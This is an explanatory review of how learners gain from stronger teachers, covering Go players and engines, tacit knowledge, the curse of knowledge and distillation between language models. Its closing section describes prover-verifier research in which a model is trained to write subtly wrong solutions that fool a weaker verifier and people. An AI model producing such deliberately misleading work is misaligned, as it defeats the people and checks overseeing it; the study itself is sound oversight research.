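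Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, associate the same technology with a loss of diversity. Play can become both more novel and less diverse, because novelty is measured against past games and diversity among today's players. Both findings could be true if most professionals drop their personal favourites for the same few corner patterns and combine them in new ways. Imitation would produce such a shared set of patterns, but so could understanding, if those patterns really are best.

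Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, look for a deeper change than the choice of opening by measuring how much the fights on the board depend on one another, which they call tension. KataGo first predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. The researchers then add a stone at random, several times over, and record in a table which groups of stones and disputed areas change their prospects together. Tension is the table's largest eigenvalue, which grows as separate fights become linked. If four groups are in two separate fights, and the two groups in each fight affect each other with strength 1, the tension is 1. If all four groups affect one another with that strength, it is 3.

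Tension in top professional games was fairly level from 1980 to 2007, began to rise in about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its pre-2008 level. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, so greater skill does not explain the rise. Beginners create a lot of tension by accident, in tangled local fights. Modern professionals have moved closer to the style of strong engines, which keep several distant areas unsettled at once.

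The early start weakens the claim that AI taught them to do so. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise coincided with the first programs of Crazy Stone's generation, but professionals had little reason to imitate programs they could easily beat. Stronger international competition, or a change in the mix of tournaments in the sample, might explain the rise before 2016 equally well. AlphaGo's successors probably contributed to the later peak, though they may have accelerated a change already under way.

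Professionals also don't seem to have simply copied where engines put their stones. They play slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, and more often in contact with enemy stones, whereas the programs in computer tournaments do the opposite. This is limited evidence against imitation, because those programs range from amateur to superhuman strength, and Leela Zero, an engine that professionals did study, places its stones much as humans do.

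In evenly balanced games, professionals make more and more serious mistakes as fights accumulate in the late middlegame, while the engines' error rate stays low. Players seem to have learned to seek complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as an engine does. This is what we would expect if judging which positions are promising is easier to learn than calculating.

### Why a better strategy may not last

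Go players can consult the engine again whenever they forget something. A community that learned from a machine and then lost access to it would have to pass the knowledge from person to person, and people might drop whatever conflicts with their habits.

Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues tested this in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), using a puzzle in which players chose a route through a small network. Each step won or lost points, and the best routes often began with a large loss, which people tend to avoid. The researchers set up 1,600 chains of eight players, in which each player saw the previous player's route before choosing one through the same network. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm that was more willing to accept losses. Players did not know whether the route they saw came from a person or an algorithm.

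On the networks where human caution lowered scores, the player right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than players in all-human chains. The second player after it scored about 13 points more, which could have been chance, and later players gained nothing. People copied high-scoring routes more often, but when routes had equal scores, they were less likely to copy those with large losses. The algorithm's routes disappeared because they looked wrong to players, even though each player could see the total score.

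A later experiment had a better result. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,155 people for a similar ten-step puzzle. The cautious strategy collected at most ten gains of 200, or 2,000 points. The best strategy accepted three losses of 50 and then collected seven gains of 400, or 2,650 points. One of the 600 people in groups without a machine discovered the best strategy. A simple learning program found it in less than five minutes, after practising on 1,000 networks.

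Fifteen groups had three of these programs in their first generation and only people in the next four. The strategy survived to the end in nine groups and died out in six. For it to survive, people had to apply it to networks they had not seen before. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each generation also described the strategy in writing, although they knew that their successors would not read it. By the standards set out earlier, many of them had understood the strategy and could use it.

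Even so, the benefit shrank over the generations. The first generation to learn from the programs scored about 405 points more than the corresponding generation in the all-human groups, and the last scored about 229 more.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why the strategy lasted longer in the second. Learners in 2026 saw the average scores of five possible teachers and usually chose the best. They then watched four demonstrations, repeated each one and tried the network themselves. Learners in 2022 saw a single route for 15 seconds. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's strategy can last if people rarely find it themselves, can learn and pass it on easily, and can see that it works better. In their simulations, strategies died out when they were hard to pass on or when chance made it difficult to tell who was doing well.

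The researchers had to search for a strategy that met these conditions. In pilot experiments, people found the simple strategies without help. Strategies that depended on long, exact sequences of actions were too complex for participants to learn and pass on. Roycroft had much the same difficulty with the two bishops.

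## Why experts often teach beginners badly

Roycroft's database contained no principles to teach. Human experts usually know some, and they share a language and a kind of brain with their pupils, but many still teach badly. Perhaps the gap in ability matters less than how much of the skill the teacher can put into words and how well the teacher judges the pupil. If the same is true of machines, failing to learn from one would be weak evidence about the limits of human minds.

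### Knowing more than one can tell

In "Knowing How and Knowing That" (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that skill does not consist of knowing rules. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and maxim that comes to mind. The pupil memorises them all but still plays stupidly, because he applies them at the wrong moments. More maxims about when to apply them would not help, since he could misapply those too.

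Ryle's general argument is that people must be able to do some things intelligently without first consulting a rule. People can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, they would need a second rule to consult the first one intelligently, a third to consult the second, and so on. Because of this regress, nobody could ever begin.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that people often use a fact they know without consulting it, so the regress never starts. In their view, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows the fact that a certain way of riding works, and thinks of that way in practical terms. Even if they are right, hearing a true sentence about riding does not by itself give a pupil this practical way of thinking.

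The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the bicycle to show how little such a sentence may help. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright again. For a lean of angle θ at speed *v*, the curve that balances the fall has a radius of

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 4 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 19 metres. At twice the speed it is about 75. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and a beginner who has learned it will still fall off.

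Tacit knowledge shows in performance, but its holder cannot fully put it into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a familiar face out of a thousand, for example, but can't explain how. Polanyi thought such knowledge could still be conveyed. Police could already get a likeness from a witness by showing pictures of noses, mouths and other features and asking which ones matched. But he thought this kind of teaching depends on the pupil to work out what the teacher has left unsaid.

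### Copying a laser from paper

The sociologist Harry Collins's study of laser building, *The TEA Set* (1974), is a good test of these ideas. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful and fairly cheap device that uses carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. Several British laboratories tried to build their own, and Collins interviewed their scientists. No laboratory succeeded with written instructions alone, or with help only from a go-between who had never built a working laser. The successful laboratories had personal contact with people who had built one, though this was not always enough.

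Because a laser either fires or doesn't, nobody could mistake agreeing with the teacher for success. The learners were also professional physicists, so a gap in general ability doesn't easily explain the case.

The builders could not write down everything that mattered because they did not know all of it themselves. For example, one wire in the circuit had to be short, and some scientists had kept it short without realising that this was important. A visitor who copied their layout would get the length right, perhaps without either side noticing, but a circuit diagram does not show how long a wire should be. Rivalry also led some scientists to answer visitors' questions but volunteer nothing more.

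Collins later distinguished knowledge that nobody has yet stated from knowledge that cannot be stated. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he points out that much tacit knowledge, like the length of the wire, is tacit only because someone kept it secret, overlooked it or assumed the reader already had it. Once somebody notices the gap, a sentence can fill it. Engineers can also state the physics of balancing on a bicycle well enough for a machine to use, but people cannot calculate fast enough to use it themselves. Collins thinks the knowledge that really resists statement belongs to a community, such as how to cycle in traffic, where the right move depends on local customs that keep changing. People acquire it by living among others who have it.

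Language models have since learned a good deal about social customs from text. People had evidently written down more of this than they realised, though it was scattered over billions of pages and rarely written as instructions. What a chess network knows is more like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Its weights determine exactly what it does, and another computer can run them, but a player cannot use them at the board.

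Experts may also have stopped noticing steps they once took consciously. Learner drivers tell themselves to check the blind spot, but after thousands of hours they do it without thinking. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, explain that skills become automatic in this way, so experts struggle to describe how they decide. Experts' accounts are often incomplete and sometimes wrong.

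One experiment that Larrick and Feiler review suggests that a description can help a beginner and hinder an expert. Doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, from an accurate list of the features visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Residents, who had the least experience, did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse when they had the list. They apparently had a routine for finding the relevant features, which the list disrupted by including irrelevant ones. An expert who tests a written lesson on himself could easily reject a description that a beginner needs.

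### Misjudging the learner

Even a teacher who could state every step would have to decide which ones the pupil needs. The teacher must therefore predict what the pupil will know or find difficult, and people who know a subject tend to overestimate how much others know about it. Psychologists call this tendency the curse of knowledge.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) measured this effect using forecasts of company earnings. In the study, 51 students read reports on eight companies and forecast each company's 1980 earnings per share. Other participants saw the same reports plus the true 1980 figures, and earned money for guessing the first group's average forecast. This second group should have ignored the true figures, because the forecasters had not seen them.

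Diamond Shamrock's earnings, for example, rose from $3.37 a share in 1979 to $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would probably matter less in 1980. That remark looks like an obvious clue to readers who know that earnings rose, but other readers see it as one of many remarks in the report.

Camerer and colleagues describe the error with a number, *w*:

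informed person's guess = w × true figure + (1 − w) × uninformed group's forecast

*w* is 0 if the informed person has set the extra knowledge aside, and 1 if that person assumes that everybody knows it. Suppose the students had forecast $3.40 for Diamond Shamrock. If the informed person guessed $3.53, halfway between that forecast and the true $3.66, *w* would be 0.5.

On average, people who made these guesses alone were biased towards the true figure, even though they earned more for accurate guesses. Thirteen of them learned the correct answer after each guess but did no better than the 19 who didn't. People who traded assets whose value depended on the first group's forecasts showed about half as much bias, perhaps because they could see from prices what other traders thought. Teachers usually have nothing like a market to correct them when they prepare a lesson.

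The bias also affects estimates of how hard a problem is. In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006), 99 students predicted how long another student would take to solve a puzzle. Those who knew the solution predicted 216 seconds on average, and those who did not predicted 281. The 14 people who attempted the puzzles took an average of 422 seconds, counting 600 seconds for each of the eight who had not finished by then.

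Knowing the solution therefore increased the error from 141 seconds to 206. Some of the error may have been deliberate, since participants earned more for longer predictions but nothing if they guessed too long. Both groups had the same pay rule, however, so it does not explain the difference between them. Most people also failed to anticipate the harm. When 53 others chose whose results would determine their own pay, 33 chose someone who knew the solution, though such predictors earned less on average.

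Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford found a much larger error. The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* describes how "tappers" chose from 25 well-known songs and tapped the rhythm on a table for a listener to identify. Listeners named three of the 120 songs tapped, or 2.5%. The tappers had predicted 50%, according to MindGlitch's *Curse of Knowledge*. Tappers can hear the tune in their heads and find it hard to imagine the taps without it.

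But a tapped rhythm leaves out the melody, so even a tapper who understood the listener perfectly might have done little better. A listener who saw the list of songs and guessed at random would have been right 4% of the time. Good teachers sometimes have to notice that a pupil lacks background and supply it. Writers often fail to do this. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Curse of Knowledge*, the psychologist Steven Pinker blames the curse of knowledge for most opaque writing, because writers don't realize that readers may need the steps that seem too obvious to mention.

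Pamela Hinds (1999) asked experts, people with some experience and novices to predict how long a novice would take to complete an unfamiliar task, such as using the functions of a mobile phone. The more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. Hinds then tried to correct the experts' estimates, first by having them recall how long they had taken to learn, and then by giving them a list of common beginner problems. Neither worked, according to the training company OpenSesame. People of intermediate skill may be better judges, since they know the task but still find parts of it hard.

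*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) measured how the bias changed as people learned. In the study, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions three times, each time seeing the correct answers and estimating what percentage of other students would know each one. Their own scores rose from 43% to 88%, while their estimates went from 9 percentage points too high in the first round to 12 points too high in the third. They also became slightly worse at distinguishing easy questions from hard ones (the correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49).

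These changes are small for such a large gain in knowledge. In a second experiment, the students saw the answers to only half the questions. Their overestimates grew only for those questions, which suggests that learning the answers was the cause. But a teacher who knows nothing about the subject would be no improvement, because students who had seen an answer were better at judging how hard the question was than those who had not, since an obscure answer suggests a hard question.

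Tullis and Feder found that their participants relied less on their own experience as it became less informative, but had nothing better to replace it with. This differs from the usual explanation of the curse, which is that people rely too much on their own experience. A student who struggles with a question on the first attempt learns something about how hard others will find it. By the third attempt the answer comes easily, and the student's experience is a poor guide to anyone else's. The lack of a better guide would explain why Hinds's experts gained nothing from thinking about beginners, though they did have a list of common problems. It also fits a later experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, in which predictions improved with experience and feedback on how people had performed. Similar feedback did not help in the earnings experiment, possibly because knowing how students misread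 one company's report is little help in predicting how they will misread the next.

### What beginners learn from better performers

*Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001) tested whether novices learned from experts, which none of the experiments above did. It used an electronic wiring task. Experts' instructions for novices contained more abstract and advanced statements, and fewer concrete ones, than beginners' instructions did. Novices taught by beginners did better on the same task than those taught by experts, but those taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field.

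The second result matters more if the aim is transfer. In the pawn ending, a beginner who has just won the game might tell a friend to put the king on e5, while an expert might recommend getting the king to one of the three squares two ranks ahead of the pawn. With the beginner's advice, the friend will probably play the first move correctly. The expert's advice may leave the friend confused about which squares to count, but it is the only advice that still applies if the whole position moves two files to the left.

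Abstract advice is useful only to someone who can connect it to something familiar. Larrick and Feiler reprint a passage by the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson that describes a procedure in vague terms, beginning with arranging things into groups. Most readers remember little of it, but readers who are told beforehand that it is about doing laundry remember the main steps in order. Knowing the topic helps them because they have done laundry many times, and no title would help someone who had never seen clothes washed.

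In *Tips From the Top* (2022), a series of studies with 8,693 participants, David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested whether advice from better performers helps people improve more. In one study, 100 people played six rounds of a word game and wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played one round, then five more with or without advice from a randomly chosen adviser. Advice helped, but advice from the best performers helped no more than advice from the rest. A similar study with darts had much the same result.

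The players nevertheless thought the top performers' advice had helped them more, though they knew nothing about who had written it, so a study that relied on pupils' own reports would have ranked the teachers wrongly. Top performers made more suggestions. *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice—They Just Give More*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the number of suggestions was the only one of seven features that consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, and that it had no relation to how much they improved.

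However, the best of 100 people who have played six rounds of a word game are hardly experts. Their lead over the others was probably small, and they had little time to develop concepts worth passing on. In *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, Young (2022) adds that players might have benefited from a longer list of suggestions if they had had more time to absorb it. She also distinguishes advice on how to do something from advice on what to do. An investor who cannot teach investing may still know which shares to buy, and a pupil can profit from that advice without learning anything, much like a chess player who copies an engine's move.

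Watching an expert can mislead beginners even more than listening to one. In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) showed people a video of a dart hitting the bull's-eye, either once or 20 times. Some then predicted how many points they would score with one dart, and others threw one. Those who had watched 20 times predicted an average of 44 points, and those who had watched once predicted 34. The people who threw averaged 21 points after watching 20 times and 27 after watching once, a difference that could easily be chance.

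Each person in the dart experiment threw only once, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Its margin of error allows for an improvement of about 5 points, roughly half of what people predicted. But two other tasks gave similar results. In a computer game where people traced a path with reversed controls, predicted scores rose from 56% after one viewing to 68% after 20, while actual scores were 48% and 49%. Repeated viewing also made people more confident that they could do the moonwalk, but outside raters did not rate their dancing any higher.

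In another of the experiments, watching many times helped viewers follow more of the steps but did not teach them how the steps would feel. When people who had watched juggling held the pins for a moment, they became less confident that they had improved. All these skills depend heavily on the body, so the results may not carry over fully to chess or mathematics. A reader who has followed a hundred proofs may well have learned more about proving than these viewers learned about darts, but the reader's confidence would still be weak evidence of that.

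### Recovering the missing steps

If experts teach badly because they leave things out, finding out what they omit should help. Cognitive task analysis is meant to do this. An interviewer asks several experts separately how they do a task, then asks, for each decision, what they noticed, what else they considered and what would have made them choose differently. The interviewer combines the answers into one procedure and asks the experts to correct it.

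Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) used the method to measure how much surgeons leave out when they teach. They recorded three experts teaching an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck, then compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps based on interviews with surgeons. On average, the experts omitted 71% of the points of clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In total, they left out about 28 of the 46 steps. They explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time.

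In the interviews, experts described 44% of the steps before the interviewer began to probe and 66% afterwards. They could therefore state much of what they had left out when someone asked the right question, as with the length of Collins's wire. The average expert still omitted a third of the list, which is why the method uses several experts. Even the full list cannot include a step that no surgeon mentioned, and the exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three teachers.

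Knowing the missing steps seems to help learners. George Velmahos and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 26 new surgical interns to either the usual training in placing a tube in a large vein or a course based on cognitive task analysis. Interns from the new course later needed an average of 3.3 attempts to find a patient's vein, compared with 6.4 for the others. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon estimated the average benefit of such courses at 0.87 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, this would move an average trainee to about the 81st percentile of the comparison group. Some of the gain may have come from other improvements to the courses, since a school that pays for weeks of interviews probably plans the rest of the course carefully too.

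A complete list of steps can overwhelm a beginner, and it cannot show which step a pupil has misunderstood. A tutor can find that out by watching the pupil work. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review found that human tutoring raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations compared with no tutoring. Computer tutors that responded to each step of a student's solution raised them by 0.76, and those that responded only to the final answer raised them by 0.31. Responding to each step seems to account for much of the benefit. The AI tutor that did well in the UK trial described earlier also worked through students' mistakes in conversation.

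Good tutoring may not require the tutor to know what the pupil is thinking. Michelene Chi, Stephanie Siler and Heisawn Jeong (2004) found that tutors greatly underestimated how many mistaken ideas their students had, much as experiments on the curse of knowledge would predict. But a tutor who responds to each step the pupil takes doesn't have to guess those ideas in advance, because the pupil's next mistake shows where the explanation failed.

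The right amount of help also changes as the pupil learns. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of research on instructional design, explains that information essential to a novice may be redundant for someone who knows more. Redundant text still takes effort to read and compare with the rest, so even a clear written explanation cannot suit everyone.

Finally, pupils need to practise, and to find out quickly how they did. Larrick and Feiler contrast weather forecasters, who learn within a day whether it rained, with clinical psychologists, who may never find out whether a diagnosis was right. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained about 90% of the time, whereas experienced psychologists were only slightly better than novices at diagnosis. Some of the difference comes from how predictable the subject is, since feedback can't teach anyone to predict a fair coin.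 People also don't have to discover everything for themselves. Medical students begin with what the profession has learned from thousands of earlier cases, and then practise applying it.

### When the teacher is a machine

Human experts have large advantages as teachers that machines may lack. When an interviewer asks about a gap in a surgeon's account, the surgeon can often recognise it and fill it in a few words. Most chess engines cannot answer such a question. A language model can, but its account of how it reached an answer may be wrong, as a human expert's sometimes is. The interviewer may also share fewer habits with the model than with a human expert, which would make it harder to notice what is missing.

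Examples may also work less well when the teacher is a machine. The physicist who copied another laboratory's layout could see the wire that mattered, even if nobody mentioned it, but a pupil shown several faces or chess positions must guess what they have in common. People with similar brains and training will often make the same guess, so a human teacher can leave much unexplained. AlphaZero may group positions by something no player would think to look for. This could be why Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the positions for one of their concepts had in common.

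Hinds's results suggest that a teacher far ahead of the pupil will misjudge what the pupil finds hard, but machines can overcome this problem more easily than people can. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues presented Maia, a chess program trained on human games to predict the moves of players at a given rating. It matched the human player's move about half the time, much more often than ordinary engines did. If Tullis and Feder are right that teachers mainly lack good evidence about learners, a system with records of millions of pupils' mistakes could judge what a beginner finds hard better than a grandmaster could.

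Teachers of intermediate ability might also help by turning an expert's abstract advice into concrete steps within the pupil's zone of proximal development. Researchers have tried a similar idea with AI models to get round the capacity gap. But a chain of teachers can lose or distort the lesson, as the puzzle experiments of Brinkmann and colleagues showed, so each pupil along the way would need testing on new cases.

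The most important difference is that every human expert was once a beginner. Even if a surgeon explains an operation badly, we know that a person can learn to do it, because the surgeon did. We don't know that people can learn an idea that only a machine has used. Still, Roycroft and the four grandmasters had nobody to put the ideas into words for them, so their teaching was much worse than what a surgical intern can get.

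## Whether weaker models learn from stronger ones

Language models are useful subjects for experiments on teaching because they can put their reasoning into words, and researchers can give the same words to many weaker models and test each one repeatedly. But researchers usually teach a model by changing its weights, and a human may learn nothing from reading a text that improves a model in this way.

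### Training on written solutions

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The outputs most relevant here are step-by-step solutions. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the usual procedure. The teacher solves a set of problems with known answers and writes out its reasoning. Researchers discard every solution that ends in a wrong answer, then train the student to reproduce the rest by minimising

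L = − Σ log P(r, y | x)

Here x is a problem, and r and y are the teacher's reasoning and answer. P is the probability that the student, given the problem, would write exactly that reasoning and answer. The sum runs over all the solutions the researchers kept.

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so P is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. If a solution had three tokens and the student gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, P would be 0.1, and the solution would add 2.3 to the total. Training adjusts the weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely. If each token's probability rose to 0.9, the solution would add only 0.32.

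The formula gives the student as much credit for wording as for the step the answer depends on. A solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty argument also passes the filter. Only a test on new problems can show whether the student has learned to solve them.

Weaker models have sometimes clearly learned from stronger ones. In one of Kajitsuka and colleagues' experiments, a student model with half a billion parameters (weights) solved 27% of a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. After training on a 72-billion-parameter teacher's solutions to other problems of the same kind, it solved 89%.

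### Whether a teacher can be too strong

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that small students often learn less from the strongest teacher, an effect called the capacity gap. They trained ten students on solutions to mathematics problems and averaged each student's scores on five tests. They compared training on short solutions with training on long ones, in which the teacher also reconsidered its steps. They also compared teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the average scores for students from the Qwen family of models.

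| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

All the students with 3 billion parameters or fewer, including two from another family, did better with short solutions, while all the larger ones did better with long solutions. The size of the teacher mattered less for small students. Those with up to 1.5 billion parameters learned more from the small teacher, but those with 3 billion did slightly better with the large one.

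Mixing long and short solutions seemed to help. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9 after training on one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 43.4 after training on short ones alone. More than half of that gain came from three extra correct answers on a 40-question test, so the gain could be luck.

Li and colleagues suspect that small students have too little mathematical knowledge to learn well from a strong teacher. Long solutions hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter student specialised in mathematics much less than an ordinary student of the same size. They also found that the words training made much more or less likely were mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "but", so some small students may have picked up the style of careful reasoning without much of the skill.

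Li and colleagues compared the students with one another but not with their own scores before training. When Kajitsuka and colleagues added those scores, they found that training had made the students worse in most cases, so the original experiments had mostly measured which training did the least damage. The models had already learned a lot of mathematics, and the new training apparently disrupted that knowledge.

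This also weakens the case for mixing. Li and colleagues had used larger batches of examples for the mixture, so the student's weights were updated only a tenth as many times. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of updates and a student of 7 billion parameters, solutions from the large teacher alone did at least as well as the mixture. A smaller student might still benefit from mixing.

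To test the capacity gap more fairly, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 tasks on which teachers scored at least 30 percentage points higher than students on average. The tasks included sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects through a series of swaps. They counted a capacity-gap effect if the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes and lost that advantage as the students grew. When the teachers differed in size, training reliably helped on 11 tasks, and the effect appeared on eight of them. When the teachers differed in the length of their solutions, training helped on ten tasks, and the effect appeared on two.

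Most of these results come from a single training run and about 100 test questions per task, so chance can easily shift a score by five points. The capacity gap probably exists, but it did not make strong teachers a bad choice. When one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students usually did at least as well as the other teacher's students, whatever the students' size.

### More examples or better explanations

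The strong teachers' advantage seems to have come mainly from solving more problems. One task was to add the missing closing brackets to a sequence. A teacher with 14 billion parameters solved 49 of the 150 training problems, and one with 72 billion solved 90. Their students' scores differed by an average of 18.5 percentage points. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used only the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the difference fell to 3.25 points.

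Across all 15 tasks, students of the larger teacher averaged 67.95% and students of the smaller one 67.49%. When students learned only from problems that both teachers could solve, the order reversed, with averages of 64.34% and 65.70%. On these problems, the larger, more capable model therefore did not produce better teaching material.

The shared problems were also easier, since they left out everything the weaker teacher had failed to solve. Students may have needed harder examples as well as more of them. Removing the same number of the strong teacher's solutions at random would help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of quantity. Either way, a student can improve a great deal from the correct solutions its teacher supplies, even if the teacher explains each one no better than a weaker teacher would. A human pupil can benefit from correct solutions too, but would struggle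 to study as many. The four grandmasters had only four examples of each of AlphaZero's concepts.

### Reading instead of training

People who read a solution in a book have to understand it using the concepts they already have. The nearest equivalent for a model is to put the explanation in its prompt without changing its weights.

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested this in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* with yes-or-no questions that require several facts. A small model answered 58% correctly with its own reasoning and 63% when it read a larger model's reasoning about each question. This result shows only that the larger model's reasoning helped with the questions it explained.

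In a test of transfer, a model with 65 billion parameters explained ten questions, two at a time, to a model with 7 billion, which then answered questions that had not been explained. The student's accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%, compared with 59% when it saw example questions with answers but no explanations. The explanations therefore added 2.6 points, but the student could get more than half of the improvement without them.

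Saha and colleagues also had the teacher predict how much each of its explanations would help. The student scored 71% when given only the 40% of explanations predicted to help most, and 63% when given all of them. Some of the teacher's explanations were wrong, and the student did better without those. But the teacher was given the correct answers when it made these predictions, and the benefit was much smaller when it wasn't. When the teacher instead started with the explanations it predicted would help least, the student's accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

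Tailoring the explanations to a particular student raised scores by only about two percentage points, which could have been chance. This result is weak support for the personal tutors that Kim and colleagues propose, though the models in this experiment were far less capable than those of 2026.

Recent models write much longer reasoning, which gives other models more information to use. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models one another's reasoning about 100 medical calculations, after a separate model had deleted any statement of the answer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 14% of the problems with its own reasoning. With the reasoning of a model about 20 times its size, it solved 34%, almost as many as the 38% the larger model solved itself. However, the larger model's reasoning may have left the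 smaller one little to do except the final arithmetic, and the experiment did not test the smaller model on new problems afterwards.

Shared reasoning also led models to the same mistakes. Pairs of models gave the same answer 25% of the time when they reasoned separately and up to 66% when they read the same text. Models averaged no more than 40% correct with any shared text, so where agreement reached 66%, pairs must have given the same wrong answer at least a quarter of the time.

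Pal and colleagues trained another model of 1.5 billion parameters by rewarding correct answers. After the training, other models given its reasoning agreed with one another 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. In a survey, 15 researchers tended to give higher ratings to reasoning that made models agree, but they did not have to use it to solve problems.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests how useful a stronger model's reasoning is to a weaker one by cutting solutions off at successive points and asking weak models to finish them. The score is the weak model's average accuracy over all the cut-off points. A weak model that can finish a problem only after seeing a quarter of the solution scores about 75%, and one that needs nine tenths of it scores about 10%. The study used only problems that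 all the strong models had solved, so no strong model gained an advantage by solving more of them.

Among the 12 strong models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weak models, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked 11th for usefulness. It writes concisely and may leave out steps it does not need, like the surgeons who left out more than half of an operation when they taught it. But Kimi K2, the third most accurate, ranked first. A very capable model can therefore write reasoning that a much weaker one can use, although Kimi K2's was long and repetitive.

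On mathematics problems, weak models could also check the more useful reasoning more reliably. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for the reasoning's length. A weak model can check a calculation by repeating it, but it has no such check for a chemistry fact it has never learned.

### Training for legibility

Strong models may explain badly because nobody has trained them to do better. Roytburg and colleagues found that several models used to score answers during training barely rewarded reasoning that helped weaker readers. Legibility, or how easily a weaker reader can follow and check reasoning, therefore has to be a separate training goal.

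In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to solve school arithmetic problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had with the model's earlier solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

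The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. The prover got the highest reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. The verifier's next round of training included the sneaky solutions, so the prover had to find new ways to mislead it.

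In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution gets Shawna's age right but then says that five times 9 is 36. A later one says that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. It multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, but both calculations are correct, so a checker who only redoes the arithmetic will miss the mistake.

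After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the model's solutions before training, and the model had become much more accurate. It gained only about half as much accuracy as it did from training for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with this training and 80% with training for correctness alone. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it is right, a small model can help train a larger one both to write clearly for people and to mislead them.

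The size of the gap between the two models also mattered. The game worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier that is too weak may be unable to check anything, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They could not rule out that better settings would have solved both problems.

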